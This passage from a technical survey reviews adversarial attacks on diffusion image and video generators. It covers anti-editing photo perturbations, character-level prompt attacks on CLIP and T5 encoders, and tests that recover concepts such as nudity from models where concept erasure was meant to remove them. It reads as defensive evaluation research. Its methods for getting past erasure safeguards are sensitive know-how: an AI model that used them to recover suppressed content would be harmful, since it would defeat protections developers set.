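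Every attack in the table ran for 100 updates, which put DeContext at a disadvantage because Shen and colleagues use 800. Grebe and colleagues checked the effect of this on 30 VetoBench pictures per editor. On FLUX.2, DeContext let through 40.0% of edits with 100 updates at 32/255, and 13.3% with 800 updates at 12/255, at about the same LPIPS (0.21). The main results therefore probably understate DeContext on FLUX.2 by a wide margin. VETO still did better there, letting through 6.7% at an LPIPS of 0.04 after 100 updates. On FIBO-Edit, the extra updates helped DeContext at some budgets and hurt it at others. The best result at 4/255 was DeContext's, with 23.3% of edits let through after 800 updates. With 30 pictures, a single edit changes the rate by more than three percentage points, so none of these differences is precise.

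A user can also retry a failed edit. Grebe and colleagues ran each FLUX.2 edit with up to five random seeds and counted a success if any attempt worked. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 7.3% against VETO and from 31.3% to 51.7% against DeContext.

The human ratings come from ten paid student and research assistants, who rated 9,000 edits, with one person per edit. In a smaller study where five people rated the same 300 edits, pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time, and the Gemini judge agreed with the majority on 87% of edits. Raters in the smaller study also said why an edit had failed. For VETO, 95% of ratings on FLUX.2 and 84% on FIBO-Edit cited something worse than visual flaws, such as a missing edit, a changed identity or another unwanted change, so slight visual damage alone doesn't explain the low edit success rates under VETO.

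### CaD and Diff-PGD

Abdel Magid and colleagues compared CaD with DeContext and Diff-PGD at 12/255, using 20 portraits and 30 full-body photographs with 15 instructions each. The figures are the percentage of edits that their model judge rated successful.

| Editor and photographs | Unprotected | DeContext | Diff-PGD | CaD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82.0 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
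| FLUX.1 Kontext, full-body | 81.6 | 24.9 | 44.2 | 5.1 |
| FIBO-Edit, portraits | 80.0 | 59.7 | 52.7 | 18.3 |
| FIBO-Edit, full-body | 81.8 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 56.4 |

The perturbations in each row have similar LPIPS values, and CaD's is always the lowest. Across all rows, the values range from 0.31 to 0.43, which is high and several times VETO's LPIPS on FLUX.2.

CaD leads by a wide margin on full-body photographs with Kontext and on portraits with FIBO-Edit. On portraits with Kontext, it leads DeContext by 5 points, but on only 20 photographs. On full-body photographs with FIBO-Edit, Diff-PGD does better, and a judge accepted 56.4% of the edits made to CaD-protected images. This is a problem for the coverage argument, because the squared penalty should help with full-body photographs. The acceptance rate is also odd, because the judge was instructed to reject edits that changed the person's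 identity, and CaD damaged faces more than Diff-PGD did, with an ArcFace similarity of 0.19 against 0.46.

Diff-PGD looks better here than it did to Shen and colleagues, who used it to show that attacking the training loss fails on these editors. By the judge's standard, it stops about a third to a half of the edits that would otherwise have succeeded. It looks weak by an identity score because its outputs keep the face fairly well (a similarity of 0.75 on Kontext portraits).

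The two studies report very different results for DeContext on FIBO-Edit. At 12/255, Grebe and colleagues found that 10.0% of closed-frame and 29.3% of open-frame edits succeeded, while Abdel Magid and colleagues measured about 60% and 66% on their two sets, with eight times as many updates. The studies used different pictures, instructions and judges, and their JSON descriptions may also differ. Grebe and colleagues have the vision-language model describe the protected photograph when the edit is made, as a real user would have to. Abdel Magid and colleagues derive the descriptions from the clean photograph, at least while computing the perturbation. If they reused those descriptions for the test edits, the editor received an accurate text description of the picture even if the attack disrupted the image tokens.

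That disagreement makes it unsafe to compare CaD with VETO using their published numbers, and no direct comparison exists. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe DeContext as the only earlier protection designed for this kind of editor and leave VETO out. They also list as a limitation that they didn't test whether CaD survives compression, resizing or purification.

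## Small prompt changes that move the text embedding

The attacks so far change a photograph, but an attacker can also change the prompt. A few extra characters can move the text embedding far enough that the model draws something else, even though a person would read the prompt the same way. Users have little reason to spoil their own pictures, so most of this work is testing. But Li, Min and colleagues (2025) point out in *T2VAttack*, a study of video generators, that prompts often pass through other people's software. An autocomplete plugin, for example, could slip in such changes.

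### Five added characters

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, added one "word" of up to five characters to prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They call the attack query-free because the search uses only the CLIP text encoder and never generates a picture. An earlier attack they cite needed 10,000 queries to the image generator per prompt.

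With $\tau$ for the text encoder, $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the prompt with the added characters, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\big(\tau(x),\, \tau(x')\big)$$

Like EditShield, the attack moves away from the clean input's own state, which here is the prompt's embedding.

Characters can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the researchers tried three kinds of search. A greedy search picks the characters that lower the similarity most. A genetic algorithm mutates 20 candidates at a time over 50 rounds. The third adapts projected gradient descent to choose among candidate tokens.

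The paper used CLIP to score the similarity between the original prompt and the generated picture, averaged over 20 prompts with ten pictures each. The score was 0.277 without an attack and 0.271 with five random characters added. It fell to 0.255 with the greedy search, 0.226 with gradient descent and 0.203 with the genetic algorithm. The paper gives no success rate, but one example helps interpret the scores. For "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the added characters turned the bicycle into something like the film robot WALL-E, and the score fell from 0.293 to 0.217.

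The effect came from the whole string of added characters, and a person reading the prompt could hardly predict it. Zhuang and colleagues had suspected that "wall" combined with an "E" in that string, but adding "E" or "WALLE" to the prompt left the bicycle in place, and "wall-E" produced a robot only occasionally.

### Choosing the dimensions that carry one object

The untargeted attack can change anything in the picture. To remove one object and leave the rest alone, Zhuang and colleagues compare only the embedding entries that respond to that object. They estimate which entries these are from pairs of sentences with and without the object, such as "A bird flew high in the sky and a young man" and "A bird flew high in the sky" for "a young man".

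Let $s_i$ be the sentence with the object, $s_i'$ the one without it, and $d_i = \tau(s_i) - \tau(s_i')$ the difference. Each pair votes on each entry $j$ with the sign of its difference:

$$I_j = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sign}(d_{i,j})\Big| > 0.9\,n, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The targeted attack then minimises the cosine similarity between $\tau(x) \odot I$ and $\tau(x') \odot I$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the unselected entries become zero. The researchers used ten pairs, each adding plus or minus one to an entry's total. The total can be 10 or 8 but not 9, so an entry passes only if all ten pairs give the same sign. If the signs were random, this would happen on average for one entry in 512, so one or two entries of a 768-entry vector would pass by chance.

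Here is an invented example with three-dimensional embeddings and three pairs, where the object is a bicycle.

| Sentence | With "and a bicycle" | Without | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bird in the sky | (1.9, 0.2, 1.3) | (0.4, 1.0, 1.0) | (+1.5, −0.8, +0.3) |
| The sun over the horizon | (1.5, 0.1, −0.9) | (0.3, 0.7, −0.5) | (+1.2, −0.6, −0.4) |
| A cup on a table | (1.8, −0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) | (+1.6, −0.9, −0.1) |

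The votes add up to +3, −3 and −1, so the attack keeps the first two entries and drops the third. Now suppose the prompt "a dog beside a bicycle" has the embedding (2, 1, 3) and the search has three candidate suffixes.

| Suffix | New embedding | Similarity, all entries | Similarity, selected entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 1, −3) | −0.29 | 1.00 |
| B | (−1, 2, 3) | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| C | (2, −4, 3) | 0.45 | 0.00 |

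The untargeted attack would choose suffix A, which leaves both bicycle entries unchanged. The targeted attack rejects A but scores B and C the same, because $I$ records only whether an entry responds to the object, not in which direction. Suffix B lowers the first entry and raises the second, which is the reverse of what adding a bicycle does. Suffix C pushes the second entry further in the direction that adding a bicycle moves it. A difference of averages, the usual starting point for a steering vector, would keep the direction of each entry's response.

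The targeted attack lowered the CLIP score for the unwanted object from 0.229 to 0.186 with the genetic algorithm, compared with 0.223 for random characters. Zhuang and colleagues give only examples to show that the rest of the picture survives, such as one where the bicycle disappears and the brick wall stays, and they report no score for the remaining content. They also don't report how well the untargeted attack removes the same objects, so it is hard to tell how much selecting entries helps.

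### When the pairs differ in other ways

The vote cancels differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps any difference that all the pairs share. In the pairs that Zhuang and colleagues used, the sentence with the object is also longer and always contains an extra "and". An entry that changes with sentence length could therefore pass the vote even if it has nothing to do with a young man.

Suppose every bicycle sentence in the invented example also mentioned a street, and the third entry is larger for sentences that mention streets. All three differences in that entry would then be positive, so the attack would select every entry. The targeted objective would then be the same as the untargeted one, and the attack would choose suffix A, which might change the scene but keep the bicycle.

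Unrelated differences that vary between pairs cause the opposite problem. If the sentences in one pair also differ in weather, that difference may flip the sign of an entry that responds to the object. The rule requires the same sign in every pair, so a single flip removes the entry. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test how sensitive their selection is to either problem.

Replacing the object in a prompt with another one makes a cleaner comparison, because the length and grammar stay nearly the same. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024) replaces the dalmatian in "A dalmatian is playfully chasing a ball in the park" with a ladybug or a white wolf. It uses the selected entries for the opposite purpose, to keep the dalmatian while changing the style of the picture.

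### Moving towards a chosen object or style

Where Zhuang and colleagues push an embedding away from its clean state, Zhang and colleagues pull it towards a target. They generate ten pictures with Stable Diffusion from a prompt such as "a photo of pizza" and encode them with CLIP's image encoder. CLIP places texts and pictures in a shared space, so the attack can compare its prompt with the pictures directly:

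$$L_{\text{match}} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{u=1}^{10} \cos\big(f_u,\, f(x')\big)$$

Here $f_u$ is the vector for picture $u$ and $f(x')$ is the vector for the altered prompt. Averaging the similarities is the same as taking the dot product with a single reference vector, the average of the pictures' unit vectors. This comparison uses one vector for the whole prompt, whereas the denoiser receives one vector per token, so the attack optimises a vector closely related to the conditioning rather than the conditioning itself.

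The search either replaces words other than nouns or adds five words to the end of the prompt. It excludes the ten words closest to the target, since otherwise it could insert the target word itself, such as "pizza". For style attacks, a second loss term limits changes to the entries for the original object.

The tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 100 clean prompts, with ten target objects and four target styles. A CLIP classifier evaluated ten images for each combination. The table gives percentages.

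| Attack | Target in at least one of ten pictures | Target in the average picture | Original object kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object, clean prompt | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Object, words replaced | 44.8 | 25.7 | – |
| Object, five words added | 35.1 | 17.9 | – |
| Style, clean prompt | 17.5 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| Style, five words added | 28.3 | 10.5 | 87.8 |
| Style, five words added, object not protected | 66.5 | 39.3 | 71.4 |

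Two earlier attacks under the same constraints reached at most 4.8% in the first column for objects. The style attack does much worse when it has to protect the original object, beating the clean prompt by only about 11 points in the first column.

These changes are also larger than five characters. Adding a single word reached the target object for only 4.8% of combinations, and replacing words worked best when the search could replace verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs at once. Many of the words the search found have an obvious link to the target, such as "pepperoni" for pizza, "deere" for a tractor and "spitfire" for a warplane. A human illustrator might also draw a pizza on reading "pepperoni", so some of these successes reflect a related word in the prompt more than a hidden weakness in the model.

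The position of the altered prompt in CLIP's space did predict success. When a CLIP text classifier assigned the altered prompt to the target category, the object appeared in at least one picture 66.9% of the time, compared with 21.8% for all altered prompts. (Both figures average over attacks with one to five added words.)

### From optimised vectors back to words

The text encoder looks up a vector for each token in a table of about 49,400 tokens, then processes these vectors into the text embedding. Gradient descent can move the looked-up vectors anywhere, including to places that match no token. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), it may settle on (0.7, 0.7), which matches neither token and so can't be typed. Some tests of concept erasure feed such learned vectors directly to the model, but a prompt attack has to produce text.

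Replacing each vector with the nearest token after the search can ruin the result, because the encoder may respond quite differently to the token. Zhang and colleagues therefore make the replacement during every update:

1. For each optimised vector, find the most similar vector among the permitted tokens.
2. Run the text encoder on those token vectors and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient at the token vectors, but apply it to the optimised ones.
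4. Repeat, and read off the tokens at the end.

Each update moves the optimised vectors slightly, until a different token becomes the nearest. The loss is always computed on real tokens, so converting the vectors to tokens at the end doesn't change the result. However, the search can only reach combinations of tokens, and the gradient at one token is a rough guide to the effect of switching to another. The paper doesn't compare its results with those from unrestricted vectors, so the effect of this restriction is unknown.

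Finding text that produces a given embedding is difficult, even when such text exists. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search to look for text that would reproduce the CLIP embeddings of 100 captions. The original captions would have scored a similarity of 1, but with the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the search reached an average of 0.89 and recovered about a third of the words. If an attack targets an arbitrary point in the embedding space, there may be no text with that embedding.

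### CAHS-Attack: more damage without gradients

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same untargeted objective as Zhuang and colleagues and the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its search doesn't need gradients, but it does need the text encoder's output for each candidate prompt.

A genetic algorithm first replaces three characters in the prompt. Each mutation either tries another character at an already changed position, or restores one position and changes a different one, so the number of changes stays at three. A tree search then starts from the best candidates and adds three characters to the end of each. At each branch, the program completes the suffix at random several times and keeps the completion least similar to the clean prompt. Ordinary tree search would average these trials, which could hide a rare but very damaging suffix.

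The table gives CLIP scores between prompts and pictures, and a lower score means a stronger attack. Short prompts have the form "A photo of [object]", and the long ones are detailed descriptions.

| Attack | Short prompts | Long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, genetic | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| CAHS-Attack, tree search only | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| CAHS-Attack, character replacement only | 0.163 | 0.256 |
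| CAHS-Attack, replacement and a fixed "###" | 0.160 | 0.257 |
| CAHS-Attack, complete | 0.149 | 0.253 |

Nearly all of the drop comes from replacing characters inside the prompt. The tree search alone does no better than the 2023 attack, and a fixed "###" does almost as well as the suffix the search finds. The suffix matters more for FID, which for short prompts is 66 with replacement alone, 111 with "###", and 119 with the complete attack. In a prompt as short as "A photo of [object]", replacing three characters can make the object's name unreadable, so it is not necessarily strange if the generator then fails to draw the object. The attack of Zhuang and colleagues addresses a rather different problem because it leaves every original word intact.

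Zhuang and colleagues reported that their older attack, a genetic search, produced a drop of 0.074 on their 20 prompts. In this much larger test, it produced a drop of only 0.022 on short prompts and no drop on long ones. Longer prompts presumably describe the picture in enough ways that a few extra characters matter less.

Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's weakness comes from its CLIP text encoder. Their experiments are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they include no attacks on a model with a different encoder.

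### Retraining the text encoder

Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide better evidence by replacing the encoder and leaving the denoiser alone. Their method, LEAF, fine-tunes a CLIP text encoder so that a misspelt prompt gets the embedding that the original encoder gives to the clean one. With $\tau_0$ for the original encoder and $\tau_\theta$ for the new one, the training loss for each caption is

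$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x'} \; \big\| \tau_0(x) - \tau_\theta(x') \big\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ may differ from $x$ by one character. To find a damaging change quickly, the program tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the worst position, and then tries 50 random characters there. It excludes changes that create a new English word, since "cat" and "car" should have different embeddings.

They then attacked Stable Diffusion XL, which uses two CLIP encoders, by changing characters in the prompt to make its embedding less similar to the clean one, as Zhuang and colleagues do. When one or more characters were changed, the pictures matched the original captions clearly better with the retrained encoders than with the standard ones. In five examples with two changed characters, the standard model drew a completely different picture for two captions, while the model with retrained encoders drew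 recognisable pictures for all five. Both models used the same denoiser, so the text encoders account for at least part of the weakness.

Retraining barely reduces accuracy on clean text. When the ViT-L/14 encoder had to find the picture for a caption, its accuracy after retraining fell from 49.1% to 48.7% on clean captions and rose from 30.7% to 40.2% when an attack changed two characters. This test also used a retrained image encoder. But LEAF trains only against character changes, and the researchers didn't test attacks that replace or add whole words.

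### T5, Llama and video

Newer image generators often use another text encoder alongside CLIP. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev as combining CLIP with T5, an encoder from a text-only language model. An attack on the CLIP embedding doesn't optimise against T5, which may still convey the original prompt.

There is little evidence on such models. All the image experiments above use generators with only CLIP encoders. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) finds "slight instability" in text-to-image models when prompts contain ordinary variations, but those variations were not optimised as attacks.

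In the closest test, Li and colleagues reran the five-character attack on four video generators, each time using the generator's own text encoder. They also tested two attacks that use the finished video, rather than the embedding, to choose prompt changes. T2VAttack-S finds the words that affect the video most and replaces up to three with close synonyms. T2VAttack-I tries 64 random words in front of the prompt, one at a time, and keeps the one that does the most damage.

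The table shows how much each attack lowered the match between video and prompt, on a scale where the clean videos score between 80 and 83. The paper reports these drops but no success rates.

| Generator | Text encoder | Five characters | T2VAttack-S | T2VAttack-I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope | CLIP | 3.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 2.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 30.1 |
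| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 0.8 | 24.2 | 21.4 |

The five-character attack has little effect on the generators with T5 or Llama encoders, but it also has little effect on ModelScope, which uses CLIP and builds on Stable Diffusion, so these results don't show that T5 or Llama resists the attack better than CLIP. The other two attacks cause larger drops, so a T5 or Llama encoder doesn't make a generator safe from small changes in wording.

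Those two attacks have a large advantage because they can test candidate changes and keep the one with the worst result. On ModelScope, T2VAttack-I lowered the score by 11.9 points with 8 candidate words and by 25.1 with 64. When Li and colleagues used the attacks to suppress motion instead, adding a single word cut Open-Sora's motion score from 67.9 to 5.5, leaving the videos almost still.

The genetic version of the five-character attack shifted ModelScope's embeddings by an average cosine distance of 0.26, more than T2VAttack-I's 0.21, but barely changed the videos. Across prompts, the size of the shift had almost no correlation with the damage. This resembles the latent shortcut in RAPID, where a large movement of an image's latent did little visible harm. Distance from the clean embedding seems to be a poor guide to the output, though closeness to a chosen target was a useful guide in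 Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

HunyuanVideo can also rewrite a prompt before generating the video. Li and colleagues say that this "effectively neutralizes" the inserted words, but T2VAttack-I still lowered the model's score by 21.4 points, slightly less than the 24.2 for synonyms. They report no comparison with and without rewriting, so its benefit is unmeasured. They also mention that software can correct misspelt additions, but they didn't test this as a defence.

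## Testing whether an erased concept is still represented

Searching through prompts and text embeddings can also bring back content that a developer has tried to remove from a generator by concept erasure. Developers modify the existing model because retraining from scratch without the relevant pictures would be very expensive.

If an erased model doesn't draw a church when someone types "church", it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or only the connection between the word and the picture. Researchers try to find out which by looking for another input that makes the model draw a church.

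### What erasure changes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, build on a common erasure method called ESD. It retrains the denoiser so that its prediction for the concept's name matches a target computed from the original model:

$$n_\theta(z_t, c_e) \;\leftarrow\; n_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\,n_0(z_t, c_e) - n_0(z_t, \varnothing)\,\big]$$

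Here $n_0$ is the original denoiser, $c_e$ is the embedding of the concept's name, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\eta$ is a positive number. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference in the bracket, whereas ESD subtracts it. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, the target for $\eta = 1$ is −0.1.

The formula sets a target only for $c_e$, so the effect on other embeddings depends on how the training generalises. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives some evidence that it may not generalise far. After ESD, neurons associated with the concept become inactive on ordinary prompts, but adversarial prompts reactivate them and the model generates the concept again.

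Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two mechanisms of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from a concept it could still generate. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept even if the guidance still points towards it. They expect removal to withstand more tests, but also to damage related concepts.

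The tests differ in what they search:

- UnlearnDiffAtk (UD) and Ring-A-Bell (RAB) search for prompts made of real tokens.
- CCE searches continuous text embeddings, including ones that no written prompt produces.
- IVO searches the starting latent, the noise from which generation begins, and leaves the prompt alone.

### AdvUnlearn and STEREO

AdvUnlearn, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a prompt search to erasure training. The training repeatedly finds a prompt that brings the concept back, then updates the model to erase the concept for that prompt too. When they simply added this search to ESD to erase nudity, UD's success rate fell from 73% to 43%, but FID worsened from 18.2 to 26.5, compared with 16.7 for the original model.

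To limit the damage, they penalized changes to the model's predictions on a set of harmless prompts and trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net. Training the text encoder gave a better balance between robustness and quality, but it leaves the denoiser with its original weights, so the denoiser can still draw the concept if it receives a suitable embedding.

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, argue that many erasure methods give a "false sense of security". Their method first uses adversarial training to find inputs that bring the concept back. It then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, using a separate "anchor" concept to limit the damage to everything else. Unlike AdvUnlearn, STEREO changes most of the U-Net's weights.

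### How BARRIER bounds activation regions

Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, use no adversarial training. They want to make large changes to how a layer handles the concept while limiting changes elsewhere. They prepare each chosen layer as follows:

1. Run the original model on examples of the concept and record the activations entering the layer.
2. Subtract their average $\mu$ and find the few directions in which they vary most.
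3. Along each direction, mark the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These ranges form a box where erasure may change the layer's response.
4. Extend the ranges outwards using activations from both the concept and the content to keep. This gives a protected box on either side.

Let $z_f$ be an activation's coordinates along the chosen directions and $z_r$ its coordinates along all the others. If training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its bias by $\Delta b$, its output changes by

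$$(\Delta W \mu + \Delta b) + \Delta W_f z_f + \Delta W_r z_r$$

where $\Delta W_f$ and $\Delta W_r$ are the parts of $\Delta W$ that act on each set of coordinates. The first term shifts every activation equally and the last acts outside the concept's main directions, so BARRIER penalises both. For the middle term, it computes the largest and smallest possible change over each protected box.

Suppose a protected box runs from 2 to 5 in one direction and from 1 to 3 in another, and an update changes one output by $0.1a - 0.2b$ at coordinates $(a, b)$. Within the box, the change ranges from −0.4 at (2, 3) to 0.3 at (5, 1). BARRIER penalises the sum of the squares of these two extremes, 0.25, which is at least as large as the squared change anywhere in the box. Earlier methods such as UCE control such changes only at selected points.

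Because the middle term is linear, limiting it in the protected boxes also limits it in the box between them, where erasure is allowed. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and a weight on the penalty controls how strict it is. The protected boxes also may not contain everything worth preserving.

BARRIER's mathematical guarantee covers only how much a protected layer's response changes. The erasure comes from a separate loss, which trains the model to make the same prediction for an unsafe prompt as for a safe one. Miksa and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't show whether the concept is gone, so this has to be tested experimentally.

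### Prompt tests and the embedding test

The table gives the percentage of attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which nudity appeared. The last two columns give FID, which measures general image quality (lower is better), and CLIP score, which measures prompt fidelity (higher is better).

| Method | No attack | UD | RAB | CCE | FID | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 | 14.13 | 31.33 |
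| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 41.93 | 5.26 | 66.31 | 13.42 | 29.41 |
| RECE | 4.21 | 53.08 | 9.47 | 46.31 | 14.90 | 30.94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 | 15.84 | 29.27 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 | 16.61 | 30.39 |

AdvUnlearn almost completely withstands both prompt tests, but CCE recovers the concept about two-thirds of the time. Resistance to prompt tests therefore doesn't imply resistance in embedding space. AdvUnlearn doesn't change the denoiser, which may explain the result, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Miksa and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn and STEREO both have lower attack success rates than BARRIER, but under CCE this is true only of STEREO.

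Lu and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested RECE on 10 objects and three art styles. The erased concept appeared in 7% of pictures with UD and 58% with learned embeddings.

STEREO withstands both kinds of test. It also beats BARRIER on all three attacks and on FID, though BARRIER has a slightly higher CLIP score. BARRIER's main achievement is reaching 13.68% under CCE without training against any attack.

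All three methods reduce general image quality. Compared with the original model, STEREO raises FID by 1.57 and lowers the CLIP score by 1.10. The changes are 1.71 and 2.06 for AdvUnlearn, and 2.48 and 0.94 for BARRIER. BARRIER has the worst FID in the table, although it was designed to preserve other content. Miksa and colleagues point out that FID rises with any shift in overall appearance, even when the images still show the right things.

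FID and CLIP scores may understate how much STEREO degrades the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 53% of the STEREO model's pictures, compared with 75% for UCE. *SuMa* (2025) also reports that STEREO withstands CCE but lowers image quality.

### Push–pull attentional anchoring

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, focus on this damage, especially to closely related concepts. Erasing Barack Obama, for example, shouldn't stop the model from drawing Will Smith. They train only the matrices that produce keys and values in cross-attention. If $p_e$ is a token embedding for the erased concept, $p_g$ one for a general replacement such as "person", and $W_0$ and $W$ a matrix before and after training, the two main losses are

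$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\big(\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\, 0\big)$$

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\cos(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\, 0\right)$$

The push loss moves the concept away from its old representation until their similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$. The pull loss keeps some of the concept's original similarity to the general term. With $m_{\text{pull}} = 0.4$, a concept that starts with a similarity of 0.5 to "person" must keep a similarity of at least 0.2. Both losses become zero once the concept meets these limits, so they stop moving it. Two other losses preserve the representation of the general term and the model's predictions for an empty prompt.

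On nudity, UD succeeded 83% of the time against push–pull anchoring and CCE only 20%, whereas CCE did better than UD against AdvUnlearn. Against STEREO, UD succeeded 8% of the time and CCE 4%, but STEREO changed ordinary pictures far more than push–pull anchoring did. Its CMMD, which measures the distance between the erased and original models' pictures for the same captions, was 139.47, compared with 1.43 for push–pull anchoring.

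STEREO's side effects look modest by FID but very large by CMMD. CMMD here compares an erased model with its original, while FID compares generated pictures with real photographs. Some of the CMMD difference could come from harmless changes in appearance, but its size shows that STEREO did much more than remove one concept.

Success rates also vary between studies. When ESD had been used to erase nudity, UD succeeded 43% of the time in Miksa et al., 73% in Zhang et al. and 92% in Chatthee et al. All three used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so other differences in the test setup must have a large effect.

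### Starting latents and functional localisation

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the IVO test and an erasure method called CeFlune. The idea for CeFlune comes from brain scanning, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest.

CeFlune runs the generator with the concept's name and again with an empty prompt, and measures how each linear module (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix) responds throughout generation. If a module's two response curves are not significantly correlated, CeFlune treats the module as responsive to the concept. It then retrains only these modules, so that predictions for the concept move away from the original ones and the modules respond as they would to an empty prompt. For "parachute", it selected six modules containing about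 1% of the model's parameters.

The next table gives average success rates in percent over six concepts, including nudity, Van Gogh's style and parachutes. RECALL, the test in the third column, searches image prompts. The CLIP scores come from ordinary captions without an attack and use a different scale from those in the BARRIER table. The original model's CLIP score was 25.75. The study doesn't report FID.

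| Method | UD | RECALL | IVO | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 58.1 | 85.6 | 94.2 | 24.99 |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.7 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 25.25 |
| STEREO | 24.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 24.74 |
| CeFlune | 26.6 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 24.57 |

STEREO resists attacks through prompts and learned embeddings, but not through starting latents. CeFlune does better but still fails more than 40% of the time, and its average CLIP score is slightly lower than STEREO's. Most of that difference comes from erasing parachutes, which lowered the score on ordinary captions to 19.58.

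Choosing the right modules seems to matter. IVO succeeded 44% of the time when Li and colleagues retrained the modules CeFlune chose, and 89% of the time when they retrained the same number of randomly chosen modules. But when they set the weights of CeFlune's chosen modules to zero, IVO still succeeded 88% of the time. The rest of the network can evidently still produce the concept, so the chosen modules are useful places to intervene but don't contain all of the model's information about it.

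### What a failed recovery can and cannot prove

A successful recovery shows that the model can still produce the concept from some input. It is strong evidence that the model still represents the concept only if the input doesn't supply it. IVO normally starts from a latent derived from a real picture of the concept. When Li and colleagues started from random noise instead, its success rate against ESD fell from 95% to 61%. The 61% is better evidence that the ESD model still represents the concept, because no example picture went into the starting latent.

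A useful control would be to run the same test on a generator trained without the concept. If the test still succeeded, the input or the detector would have to be the cause. Miksa and colleagues include a model retrained without the concept for image classification, but not in their table of attacks on the image generator.

A failed recovery shows only that a particular search didn't find a working input. A perfect search of embeddings would do at least as well as a prompt search, because every prompt has an embedding. Yet CCE, which searches embeddings, succeeds less often than UD, which searches prompts, against both BARRIER and push–pull anchoring. There must therefore be working embeddings that CCE missed or couldn't reach. Lu and colleagues found that prompt and embedding searches both failed on models that had supposedly lost the concept "church", but adding extra noise during generation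 brought churches back.

A model can also pass because it draws everything badly. In Li and colleagues' tests, a method called SAeUron erased Van Gogh's style completely, but a detector also failed to find any of five unrelated objects, such as apples and bicycles, in the model's pictures. Li and colleagues' version may not have worked properly, since Miksa and colleagues report nearly normal image quality for SAeUron on nudity. A low recovery rate is therefore weak evidence of successful erasure unless the model still draws other things well.

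Retraining also doesn't settle whether an erased concept is still represented. Li and colleagues briefly retrained six erased models on Van Gogh-style pictures. The style came back in every picture from the CeFlune model but in only 27.5% of those from AdvUnlearn, even though AdvUnlearn hadn't changed the denoiser that originally produced the style.

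## Steering vectors: changing hidden states directly

A tester looking for erased content has to find an input that puts the model into the right internal state. Someone who runs the model can set the state directly, by adding a fixed vector to the numbers that one layer passes to the next:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. If $v$ points from "sad" to "happy", a positive $\alpha$ should make the people in a picture look happier and a negative $\alpha$ sadder. The prompt stays the same, as it does when someone overwrites attention weights by hand.

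### Estimating the vector from averages

The usual way to find $v$ is to subtract the average hidden state of examples without the concept from that of examples with it. Suppose the hidden state has only two coordinates. The concept examples give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (4, 1), and the neutral examples give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is then

$$v = (4, 1) - (1, 2) = (3, -1)$$

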